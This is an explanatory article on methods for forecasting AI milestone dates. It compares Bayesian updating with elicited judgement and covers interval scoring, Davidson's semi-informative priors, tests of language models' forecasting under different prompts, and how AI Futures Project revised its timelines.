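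There is also an objection to using Bayesian analysis as the standard. *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013) argues that the supplements to the guide changed the goal of uncertainty analysis. The old goal was a success rate, or how often a laboratory's intervals contain the true value. The Bayesian literature on measurement has not specified what replaces it. A forecaster who cares about calibration has the same concern. Matching a Bayesian interval is useful evidence that her arithmetic is coherent, but only a record of hits and misses can show that her intervals are well calibrated.

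### When the data bear on the judgement

If some of the judged values fit the data badly, Bayesian updating gives those values less weight. Component elicitation keeps them all.

Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, measured the effect of this difference with simulated data based on UK Biobank, a large British health study in which many participants' outcomes were missing. They suspected that a person's outcome affected whether it was missing, which would bias the results. Standard methods that ignored this gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect only 7% to 48% of the time.

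Kawabata and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the bias. The simpler method drew the strength of the link between outcome and missingness directly from a judged distribution, and the Bayesian method updated that distribution with the data. When the judged distribution was reasonably accurate and precise, the two methods performed equally well. When it was very vague, the Bayesian method still removed most of the bias, while the simpler method did no better than the standard methods.

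This result probably overstates the Bayesian method's advantage. The researchers knew how they had generated the data, and gave the Bayesian analysis a correct list of the variables that affected missingness. The two methods also used different statistical models, so updating may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a forecaster who has no idea of the answer should check whether the data rule out part of a very wide range before she gives it.

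Updating can also reveal something about the errors themselves. *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* reanalyses a study of night-shift work and breast cancer in which researchers could check people's memories against payroll records. Of the 58 patients whose records showed night shifts, 50 reported them, as did 374 of the 464 people without cancer. An earlier analysis had corrected for faulty memory with fixed error rates. The Bayesian analysis gave what could be considered a qualitatively different answer, an odds ratio of 0.98 with a credible interval from 0.30 to 1.71, where 1 means no association. It also produced distributions for the error rates, which researchers can use in later studies. (Fixed rates are cruder than judged ranges, so this is not a direct test of component elicitation.)

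It isn't always obvious whether data bear on a judged quantity. *When Is a Sensitivity Parameter Exactly That?* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2018) proposes a formal definition of a "pure" sensitivity parameter and a diagnostic that shows how far a given quantity departs from it. A simpler check for AI dates is to ask whether a surprising result from METR last month would have changed the range, as it clearly would have for the doubling time.

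### A prior that conflicts with the data

Suppose the forecaster's prior for the doubling time is centred on 196 days, METR's estimate for the full series since 2019, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. She updates it with the 89-day estimate for systems released since 2024, which she gives a standard deviation of 0.15. To keep the arithmetic simple, she treats the two estimates as independent evidence. A real analysis would need a prior based only on earlier systems, because the 196-day figure already includes the recent ones.

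If both distributions are normal on the logarithmic scale, each estimate gets a weight proportional to one over its squared standard deviation:

weight of the data = (1 / 0.15²) / (1 / 0.15² + 1 / 0.30²) = 0.8

ln(posterior median) = 0.8 × ln 89 + 0.2 × ln 196 = 4.65

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1 / 0.15² + 1 / 0.30²) = 0.134

The posterior median is about 104 days, with a 90% range of 84 to 130. Component elicitation gave a range of 88 to 194 days, using the example's model error of 0.24 around 131 days. The posterior range for the milestone is October 2027 to September 2028, so its latest date is roughly the central date of the original forecast.

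The narrow range is an advantage only if the prior and the data are both sound. They are 0.79 apart on the logarithmic scale, and their combined standard deviation is √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.335, so the gap is 2.35 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the forecaster had judged both errors correctly. She has good reason to suspect that she misjudged one of them, or that the doubling time has changed.

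The posterior doesn't reflect this suspicion, because its standard deviation depends only on the 0.30 and the 0.15, not on how far apart the estimates are. If the recent systems had also doubled every 196 days, matching the prior, the standard deviation would still be 0.134 and the range would be 157 to 244 days. On the logarithmic scale, that range is exactly as wide as the one from the conflicting estimates.

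The elicited range widens when the estimates disagree, because the forecaster based it on the gap between METR's fastest and slowest doubling times. But it doesn't narrow when sampling error falls. If METR tested twice as many systems and found the same three doubling times with half the sampling error, her range for model error would still be 88 to 194 days.

### Bayesian ways to handle the conflict

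The narrow posterior comes from assuming normal distributions and a constant doubling time, and a Bayesian can change both assumptions. The table gives the results for the same two estimates.

| Analysis | Median doubling time | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior and normal data error | 104 days | 84 to 130 days |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 97 days | 75 to 124 days |
| Heavy-tailed data error | 116 days | 86 to 197 days |
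| Equal weights on the old and recent trends | 116 days | 73 to 288 days |
| Discrepancy term of 0.30 | 138 days | 96 to 199 days |
| Component elicitation | 131 days | 88 to 194 days |

A heavy-tailed distribution allows for occasional large errors that a normal curve treats as almost impossible. The second and third rows use a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and keep the original 0.30 or 0.15 as its scale. If the forecaster uses a heavy-tailed prior, she accepts that the prior may be badly wrong, and the answer moves towards the data. A heavy-tailed data error instead allows for the recent trend being misleading, and it extends the range to almost 200 days. She can't determine from the data whether to distrust the prior or the recent trend.

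The fourth row uses model averaging, the Bayesian version of weighting rival forecasting models. It gives equal weight to a continuation of the recent trend and a return to the old one. Bayesian updating would normally give more weight to the forecasting model that predicted the data better, but these two could agree completely about the past and differ only about the future, so past data wouldn't change the weights. Where rival curves fit METR's results about equally well, as in the four-curve reanalysis, the weights also stay close to her starting weights.

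The fifth row adds a discrepancy term, an idea that Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) developed in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. They were concerned with simulations that remain wrong even with the best possible settings. In simplified form, their equation is

observation = simulation output + discrepancy + measurement error

Without the discrepancy, every mismatch must be attributed to the settings or to measurement error, and the analysis can assign very high probability to the wrong settings. In the example, the discrepancy is the difference between the recent doubling time and the one that will apply until the milestone. If the forecaster gives it a standard deviation of 0.30, the variance of the 89-day estimate as a predictor of the future doubling time rises from 0.15² to 0.15² + 0.30², and the estimate's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

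The resulting range is close to the elicited one, but it depends on the size of the discrepancy. The forecaster has to judge that size, as in component elicitation, because METR's past results can't show how much the doubling time will change. Leaving the discrepancy out of a Bayesian analysis amounts to assuming it is zero.

A Bayesian can also ask about dates instead of slopes. Falconer and colleagues describe predictive elicitation, in which the analyst asks about observable values and works back to the prior that would produce them. This is more complex than asking about the prior directly, and takes longer. Oganisian (2026) provides worked examples of Bayesian sensitivity analyses and public code, which reduce some of the work.

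### Comparisons in other fields

Climate scientists have used both formal Bayesian analysis and expert judgement to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined evidence on physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates in a Bayesian analysis and got a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) weighed similar evidence by expert judgement in 2021 and gave a "likely" range, meaning at least 66% probability, of 2.5 to 4.0°C. Its likely range in 2013 was 1.5 to 4.5°C.

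The IPCC had access to the Bayesian study, so the close agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The formal analysis also required judgement. Sherwood and colleagues' 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C, but other plausible assumptions widened it to 2.0 to 5.7°C. Nobody can score either method against the actual outcome, because the climate takes centuries to settle at its final temperature.

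Population forecasters have also tried both direct expert judgment and Bayesian analysis. Billari, Graziani and Melilli (2012) asked experts for scenarios of fertility, mortality and migration, including how a later value would depend on an earlier one, and derived a probability distribution for the future population. In 2014, they instead treated the experts' answers as data in a Bayesian analysis, which let them estimate the correlation between experts' views from the answers rather than assume it. They applied the Bayesian version to Italy's population from 2010 to 2065, so most of that forecast cannot yet be checked.

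Forecasts of energy technology costs can be scored against outcomes. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past forecasts with statistical ones for six technologies whose 2019 costs were known. The statistical forecasts assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage either each year or with each doubling of production. Their ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to them. Yet almost all the forecasts, whatever the method, underestimated how far costs would fall.

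This is the most relevant of the three comparisons for AI dates, which also depend on extrapolating steady rates of progress. It supports starting from a fitted trend, as the example does, rather than asking experts for the whole range. However, it doesn't test Bayesian updating against component elicitation, because the experts judged costs directly and the statistical forecasts came from past data.

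### Recalibrating experts

Analysts can also combine experts with a Bayesian method instead of Cooke's weights. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a decision-maker starts with her own prior and treats each expert's forecast as evidence. A likelihood expresses how that expert's forecasts tend to relate to the truth. For example, if an expert's dates usually turn out to be too late, the decision-maker moves to an earlier date than the expert gave.

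Cooke's method doesn't correct the experts' distributions in this way. It takes a weighted average of them, which is known to be too wide when the experts are perfectly calibrated. Most experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the extra width may happen to help.

The Bayesian approach is also useful for a single forecaster with a short record. Suppose other forecasters' records suggest that her 90% intervals will contain the truth about 70% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as ten seed questions. Her own record of 12 hits out of 20 then changes the estimate to

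(7 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 63%

Her widening factor is 1.82, compared with 1.95 from her own record alone. If she had only five seeds and three hits, her raw hit rate would still be 60%, but the combined estimate would be 67% and the factor 1.70, because the estimate gives more weight to the record of others when she has less evidence of her own.

Falconer and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which a statistical model learns an expert's biases from past estimates and corrects new estimates for them. This is impossible without past estimates.

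Seed questions provide outcomes for scoring both Cooke's method and the Bayesian one. But McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to combine expert judgments, and no established theory for choosing one. The choice of prior and likelihood affects the Bayesian result, just as the choice of seed questions affects Cooke's result.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 2021, Tom Davidson published a Bayesian forecast of artificial general intelligence that uses almost no information about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and updates his estimate of that chance as failures accumulate.

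The simplest formal Bayesian method is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1 / (n + 2). If we count from the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, usually regarded as the start of AI research, 65 years of failure give a 1 in 67 chance of success in 2022. But by the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

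Davidson therefore judges the chance of success in the first trial, f, from past cases, such as ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. He also chooses a number of "virtual successes", v, which sets how slowly the estimate responds to failure. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

v / (v / f + n)

If f is 1 in 100 and v is 1, then 100 failures halve the chance to 1 in 200. If v is 10, the same 100 failures reduce it only to 1 in 110.

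With v set to 1, as in most of Davidson's report, the chance of success within the next k trials is

k / (1 / f + n + k − 1)

For calendar years, Davidson's central estimate is a 4% chance by 2036, which requires a starting value f of about 1 in 300. (Epoch AI gives his best guess for f as 4%, but that would make the chance by 2036 about 14%.) With f at 1 in 300, 65 years of failure reduced the yearly chance only to 1 in 365, so the Bayesian result depends mostly on the judged starting value.

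Davidson also tries other definitions of a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have worked on AI, the chance by 2036 is 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, the chance is 15%. He weights the three definitions equally and gets an overall estimate of 8%.

He lists the method's use of limited evidence as a weakness, because it can't take account of how close AI systems already are to the goal. Time horizons are evidence of that kind, so the method is a poor substitute for the trend in the worked example. It is more useful for a judgement with little direct evidence, such as the chance that the trend will end. With f set to 1, the second formula becomes the rule of thumb that gave a 27% chance of METR's trend ending before the milestone. If the forecaster gives a new trend a 1 in 10 chance of ending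 in its first year, the 27% falls to 14%.

### Prompting language models to reason either way

Researchers have tested whether language models forecast better when told to list their uncertainties or to reason in Bayesian terms. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in 2024, on subjects such as elections, weather and the economy. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability.

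One prompt instructed the language model to list uncertainty in the data, flaws in its reasoning and unexpected events before answering. These categories are close to those in component elicitation, except for the third. Another prompt instructed the model to start with a prior, update it with each piece of information using Bayes' rule, and give the final posterior.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The four language models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

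| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| List sources of uncertainty | −0.005 (not significant) | 14.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 (significantly worse) | 19.9 points |

The Bayesian prompt produced more extreme forecasts than any other, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because a prompt to reason step by step also moved forecasts away from 50%, to an average distance of 17.2 points, without making them less accurate. The researchers suspect that the language models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

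A second study added two language models trained to reason at length before answering. The only prompt with a significant effect made the forecasts worse by 0.023. It was written by superforecasters and asked for the odds of the event, then for new odds if certain related statements were true.

All six language models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The forecasts were also single probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether either prompt improves an interval. An analyst who wants a Bayesian forecast from a language model would do better to ask it for the prior and the likelihood and calculate the posterior separately.

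## Testing the intervals and revising them

Neither component elicitation nor a Bayesian analysis guarantees a good interval, so the forecaster needs to test hers. The milestone is a poor test because it is years away and will give her only one hit or miss. She can test her method sooner on seed questions, AI questions that resolve within months, and past events.

### AI questions that resolve sooner

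In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Her forecast may turn out better than she thought in March, because METR's 95% interval for that system ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the second-hand figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is close to the top of her range.

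She also named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance for each harder one. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. She checked them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had achieved or probably achieved three of the easier tasks, such as solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had arguably managed one of the harder ones, producing a publishable mathematics paper.

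Cotra concluded that AI was becoming able to do her chosen tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Most AI questions that resolve quickly have the same bias toward easily specified tasks.

Forecasters can also test their intervals on companies' own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing four to eight hours of human work rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. A forecaster could give a 90% range for the next figure and probably check it within months, if OpenAI keeps measuring the same way.

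### Forecasting the past

To test a method on the past, the forecaster picks an earlier date, uses only the data available then, and compares the resulting interval with what happened. For example, she could start from OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025 with a time horizon of 110 minutes, and forecast when the horizon would reach 12 hours. With the 207-day doubling time from METR's 2025 paper,

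waiting time = log₂(720 / 110) × 207 days = 561 days

The worked example's total standard deviation of 0.31 gives a 90% interval of about 340 to 930 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after 295 days, which is below the interval. The larger standard deviation of 0.52, for a forecaster with a poor record on seed questions, gives an interval of about 240 to 1,320 days, which includes 295 days.

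The test is imperfect because METR measured the two systems on different sets of tasks. The 0.31 also comes from 2026 and reflects some knowledge of the faster trend. That knowledge should have made the interval more likely to contain the result, but the result still fell outside it.

Repeating the test from many starting dates adds less evidence than it seems to. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, studied 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth, but these covered only about 32 years. Forecasts for overlapping periods tend to share errors, because the same recession makes all of them less accurate. METR's series covers about seven years, so it can contain only two non-overlapping waits of 967 days, the length in the example.

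### The interval score

A forecaster can raise her hit rate simply by giving wider intervals. The interval score removes this incentive by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from L to U and a true value y, it is

score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × (distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 20 points to the score. For an 80% interval, each unit adds 10 points. Lower scores are better.

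Suppose one forecaster says METR will report a one-month horizon in 10 to 22 months, and another says 14 to 18 months, both with 90% probability. If the report comes at 16 months, the first forecaster scores 12 and the second scores 4. If it comes at 20 months, the first still scores 12, but the second scores 4 + 20 × 2 = 44.

The table shows the average score when errors follow a normal curve, measured in standard deviations of the true error.

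| Width of the 90% interval | Hit rate | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 59% | 6.3 |
| Correct width | 90% | 4.1 |
| Twice the correct width | 99.9% | 6.6 |

The forecaster with the widest intervals looks best on hit rate alone, but her interval score is slightly worse than that of the forecaster whose intervals are half as wide as they should be. For AI dates, it makes sense to calculate the score from the logarithms of the waiting times, so that a question with a ten-year wait doesn't outweigh ten questions with waits of a few months.

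Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that the hit rate can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. A forecaster who hits all ten of her short-range questions and eight of her ten long-range ones has an overall hit rate of 90%, but her short-range intervals may be too wide and her long-range ones too narrow. She should therefore look at the two groups separately and check whether her misses fall about equally on the early and late sides of her intervals.

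### How little twenty questions prove

Suppose an analyst trusts any forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth on at least 17 of 20 questions. A forecaster whose true hit rate is only 70% will pass this test about 11% of the time, and a calibrated forecaster will fail it about 13% of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 41, these rates fall to about 4% and 2%.

The correction for expert error is just as uncertain. The forecaster with 12 hits out of 20 multiplied the width of her intervals by 1.95. But the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the right factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.5.

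These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the hits have a correlation r with each other, n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty questions are worth about four. Twenty seed questions about AI could easily be that closely related.

### Updating the old answer or asking again

Forecasters will get new data before the milestone is reached. Engineers face the same situation when they estimate the reliability of a machine they are still designing. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) describes two ways to revise such an estimate as test results come in. The analyst can apply Bayes' rule to the experts' original distribution or ask the experts again (re-elicitation).

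Bayesian updating has the advantage of a fixed rule. Once the engineers have agreed on a prior and a statistical model, the test results determine the answer. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on their article, Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) accept that this can make assumptions more transparent. But the parties still have to agree on the prior, which can be difficult if they understand how much depends on it.

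Asking the expert again is useful because the statistical model can leave out evidence. A Bayesian analysis that takes in only METR's time horizons would not change in response to a sudden rise in sales of coding agents, but an expert answering again can take that rise into account. If her new answer differs from the calculated posterior, either she is being inconsistent or the statistical model has missed something, and the analyst can look into which it is.

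Bedford and colleagues warn that in a Bayesian analysis, the more data engineers have on a previous machine, the more slowly their reliability estimate adjusts to a redesign. They prefer to have experts judge how much the redesign changes the reliability. Similarly, data from years when time horizons grew more slowly could make an estimate of the current doubling time too long.

There is little evidence that re-elicitation works well in practice. In their reply, Bedford and colleagues report only limited success with it at aerospace companies. They also cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's conditions for improving such judgements, which include plenty of practice on similar tasks and clear outcomes, but someone forecasting a single distant AI date has neither.

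A forecaster can use both methods. When METR publishes new results, she can update the doubling time by formula and re-estimate the chance of a break by judgment. If she makes her estimate before seeing the calculated posterior, she can't copy it.

### Revising too little or too much

Experiments have found that people often react too weakly to evidence. In a problem the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag contains 70% red poker chips and another 70% blue. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%.

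People also overreact. Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to detect when a random process had changed, and found that they overreacted most when changes were rare and the signals were noisy. A forecaster watching METR's results for a break in the trend is in much the same position. In a large tournament on geopolitical questions, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that the more accurate forecasters tended to make frequent, small revisions. This doesn't show that small revisions make people accurate, and sometimes the evidence justifies a large one.

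A forecaster can check whether her revisions keep moving the date in the same direction. If they do, she could have predicted the next revision and should have made it earlier. Small shifts to a later date are an exception, because they can result simply from time passing without the milestone being reached.

### What the passage of time shows

The worked example includes a 15% chance that the trend breaks. Suppose the end of 2029 arrives, 1,425 days after the starting date, and no AI system has reached the milestone. The probability of waiting that long was 10.7% if the trend holds and 94% if it breaks. Therefore

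P(break | no milestone) = (0.15 × 0.94) / (0.15 × 0.94 + 0.85 × 0.107) = 61%

The forecaster now thinks a break is more likely than not, although she has learned only that the milestone hasn't happened. The table gives the results for other years.

| No milestone by the end of | Chance that the trend has broken | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| (Original forecast) | 15% | December 2028 |
| 2027 | 17% | February 2029 |
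| 2028 | 31% | December 2029 |
| 2029 | 61% | August 2032 |
| 2030 | 86% | December 2035 |

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast changes little, because it would probably not have arrived by then. Another year without it moves the median ten months later, and each of the two years after that moves it more than two and a half years later. If the milestone still has not arrived at the end of 2029, the 90% interval would run from February 2030 to July 2049, a width of more than 19 years, compared with 11 for the original.

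Forecasts of a fixed event usually become more certain as the date approaches. For example, Krüger and Plett suggest that a mid-September forecast of German growth needs an 80% interval of about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 for the next. But the expected date of an AI milestone can move later. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said it expects its uncertainty to shrink on average as data arrive, but that it could grow if the milestone starts to look further away.

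The calculation above is Bayes' rule in its simplest form. The forecaster gives every date that has passed a likelihood of zero and every later date a likelihood of one, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. She avoids the main difficulty with a full Bayesian analysis because she doesn't need to estimate any measurement noise.

Component elicitation builds the interval without a likelihood for noisy data, so it needs no Bayesian updating at that stage. But once the forecaster has published a distribution, she has to update it by removing the dates that have passed without the milestone. Otherwise she would be giving some probability to dates on which she knows it didn't happen.

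This update is valid only if someone could have seen the milestone happen. In the example, if METR has no tasks long enough to measure a 2,000-hour horizon, the forecast stays unresolved, and four years without an announcement is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Interim measurements are more useful. The trend reaches 167 hours in June 2027, so if METR reliably measures the best system at 40 hours that month, the forecaster has reason to suspect a slowdown long before 2029.

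### How AI Futures Project revised its dates

AI Futures Project has published its revisions and many of the reasons for them. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AI that can match the best human experts at almost any mental task.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for Lifland's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the AI 2027 simulation |
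| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Early results from the new forecasting model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in time horizons |

The delays in 2025 came largely from changes to the group's forecasting models. New data played a larger part in the April 2026 update. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new set of tasks and results for three new AI systems among its reasons. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

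Judgement still accounted for part of the revision. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one. That removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings, which would take about six months at a steady four months each, or roughly a third of the total change in his date for that milestone.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed of 20 times. In the simplest version of the method,

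waiting time = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

This gives May 2028. But Kokotajlo puts the lower bound for the current speed at about 1.04 times, which would delay the date to spring 2030. The group also used METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing the inputs.

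The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. The dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group had previously been unclear about this, so part of any difference from April may come from the new condition. Brendan Halstead, the third author, explicitly allowed for what the forecasting model might have missed by reducing its 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60%.

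The largest recent revision followed a METR report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Before the report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Five days after the report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected such an AI to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

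Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this change the data justify. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people should have revised their dates months earlier, but that some have now overcorrected. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam reports slower growth for real work at OpenAI, which also counts against such an early date.

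### Did the earlier intervals allow for these changes?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) gave 80% intervals for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Adjusted for factors outside the simulation, Lifland's interval ran from 2026 to after 2050 and Jurkovic's from 2026 to 2040. Both contain all the group's later medians for similar coding milestones. Such wide intervals pass this test easily, and the test compares them with later forecasts rather than with outcomes.

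"After 2050" also makes Lifland's interval impossible to score, because it has no definite width. Jurkovic's interval would score 14 if the milestone arrived in 2027, and 14 + 10 × 5 = 64 if it arrived in 2045.

The ranges from the simulation alone were less robust. When Lifland revised the simulation in May 2025 in response to feedback, the median of the time-horizon version moved from 2027 to 2029, and the late end of its 80% interval moved from 2039 to 2052. AI had hardly changed in a month, so the original April interval had left out much of the error in the forecasting model. Lifland's adjusted median of 2030 had already allowed for some of that error.

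### A checklist for published intervals

A reader can ask the following questions about any published interval for an AI date:

1. **Could a stranger tell whether the milestone has happened?** The forecast should name who decides, and what happens if nobody can measure it.
2. **What does the forecast assume?** A date that assumes no slowdown isn't a forecast of what will happen if governments may intervene.
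3. **Is the main date a median or the single most likely year?** According to AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared its old most likely year with a newer median or similar figure, which exaggerated the delay.
4. **Does the interval have a stated probability and two definite ends?** Without them, nobody can score it.
5. **Which errors does it include?** A range based only on resampled data leaves out the choice of trend and the forecaster's own error.
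6. **How likely is a broken trend, or no milestone at all?** The reader should be able to see how the late end changes with a different answer.
7. **How have the forecaster's earlier intervals done?** The record should cover intervals made by the same method, and give interval scores and the number of independent questions as well as the hit rate.
8. **What should happen before the milestone?** Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes that it were more precise and included intermediate predictions.
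9. **Does every revision have a date and a reason?** Lifland moved his median from about 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and no longer remembers exactly why.
10. **Has the forecaster removed the dates that have passed?** If the milestone is late, the chance of a broken trend should have risen too.
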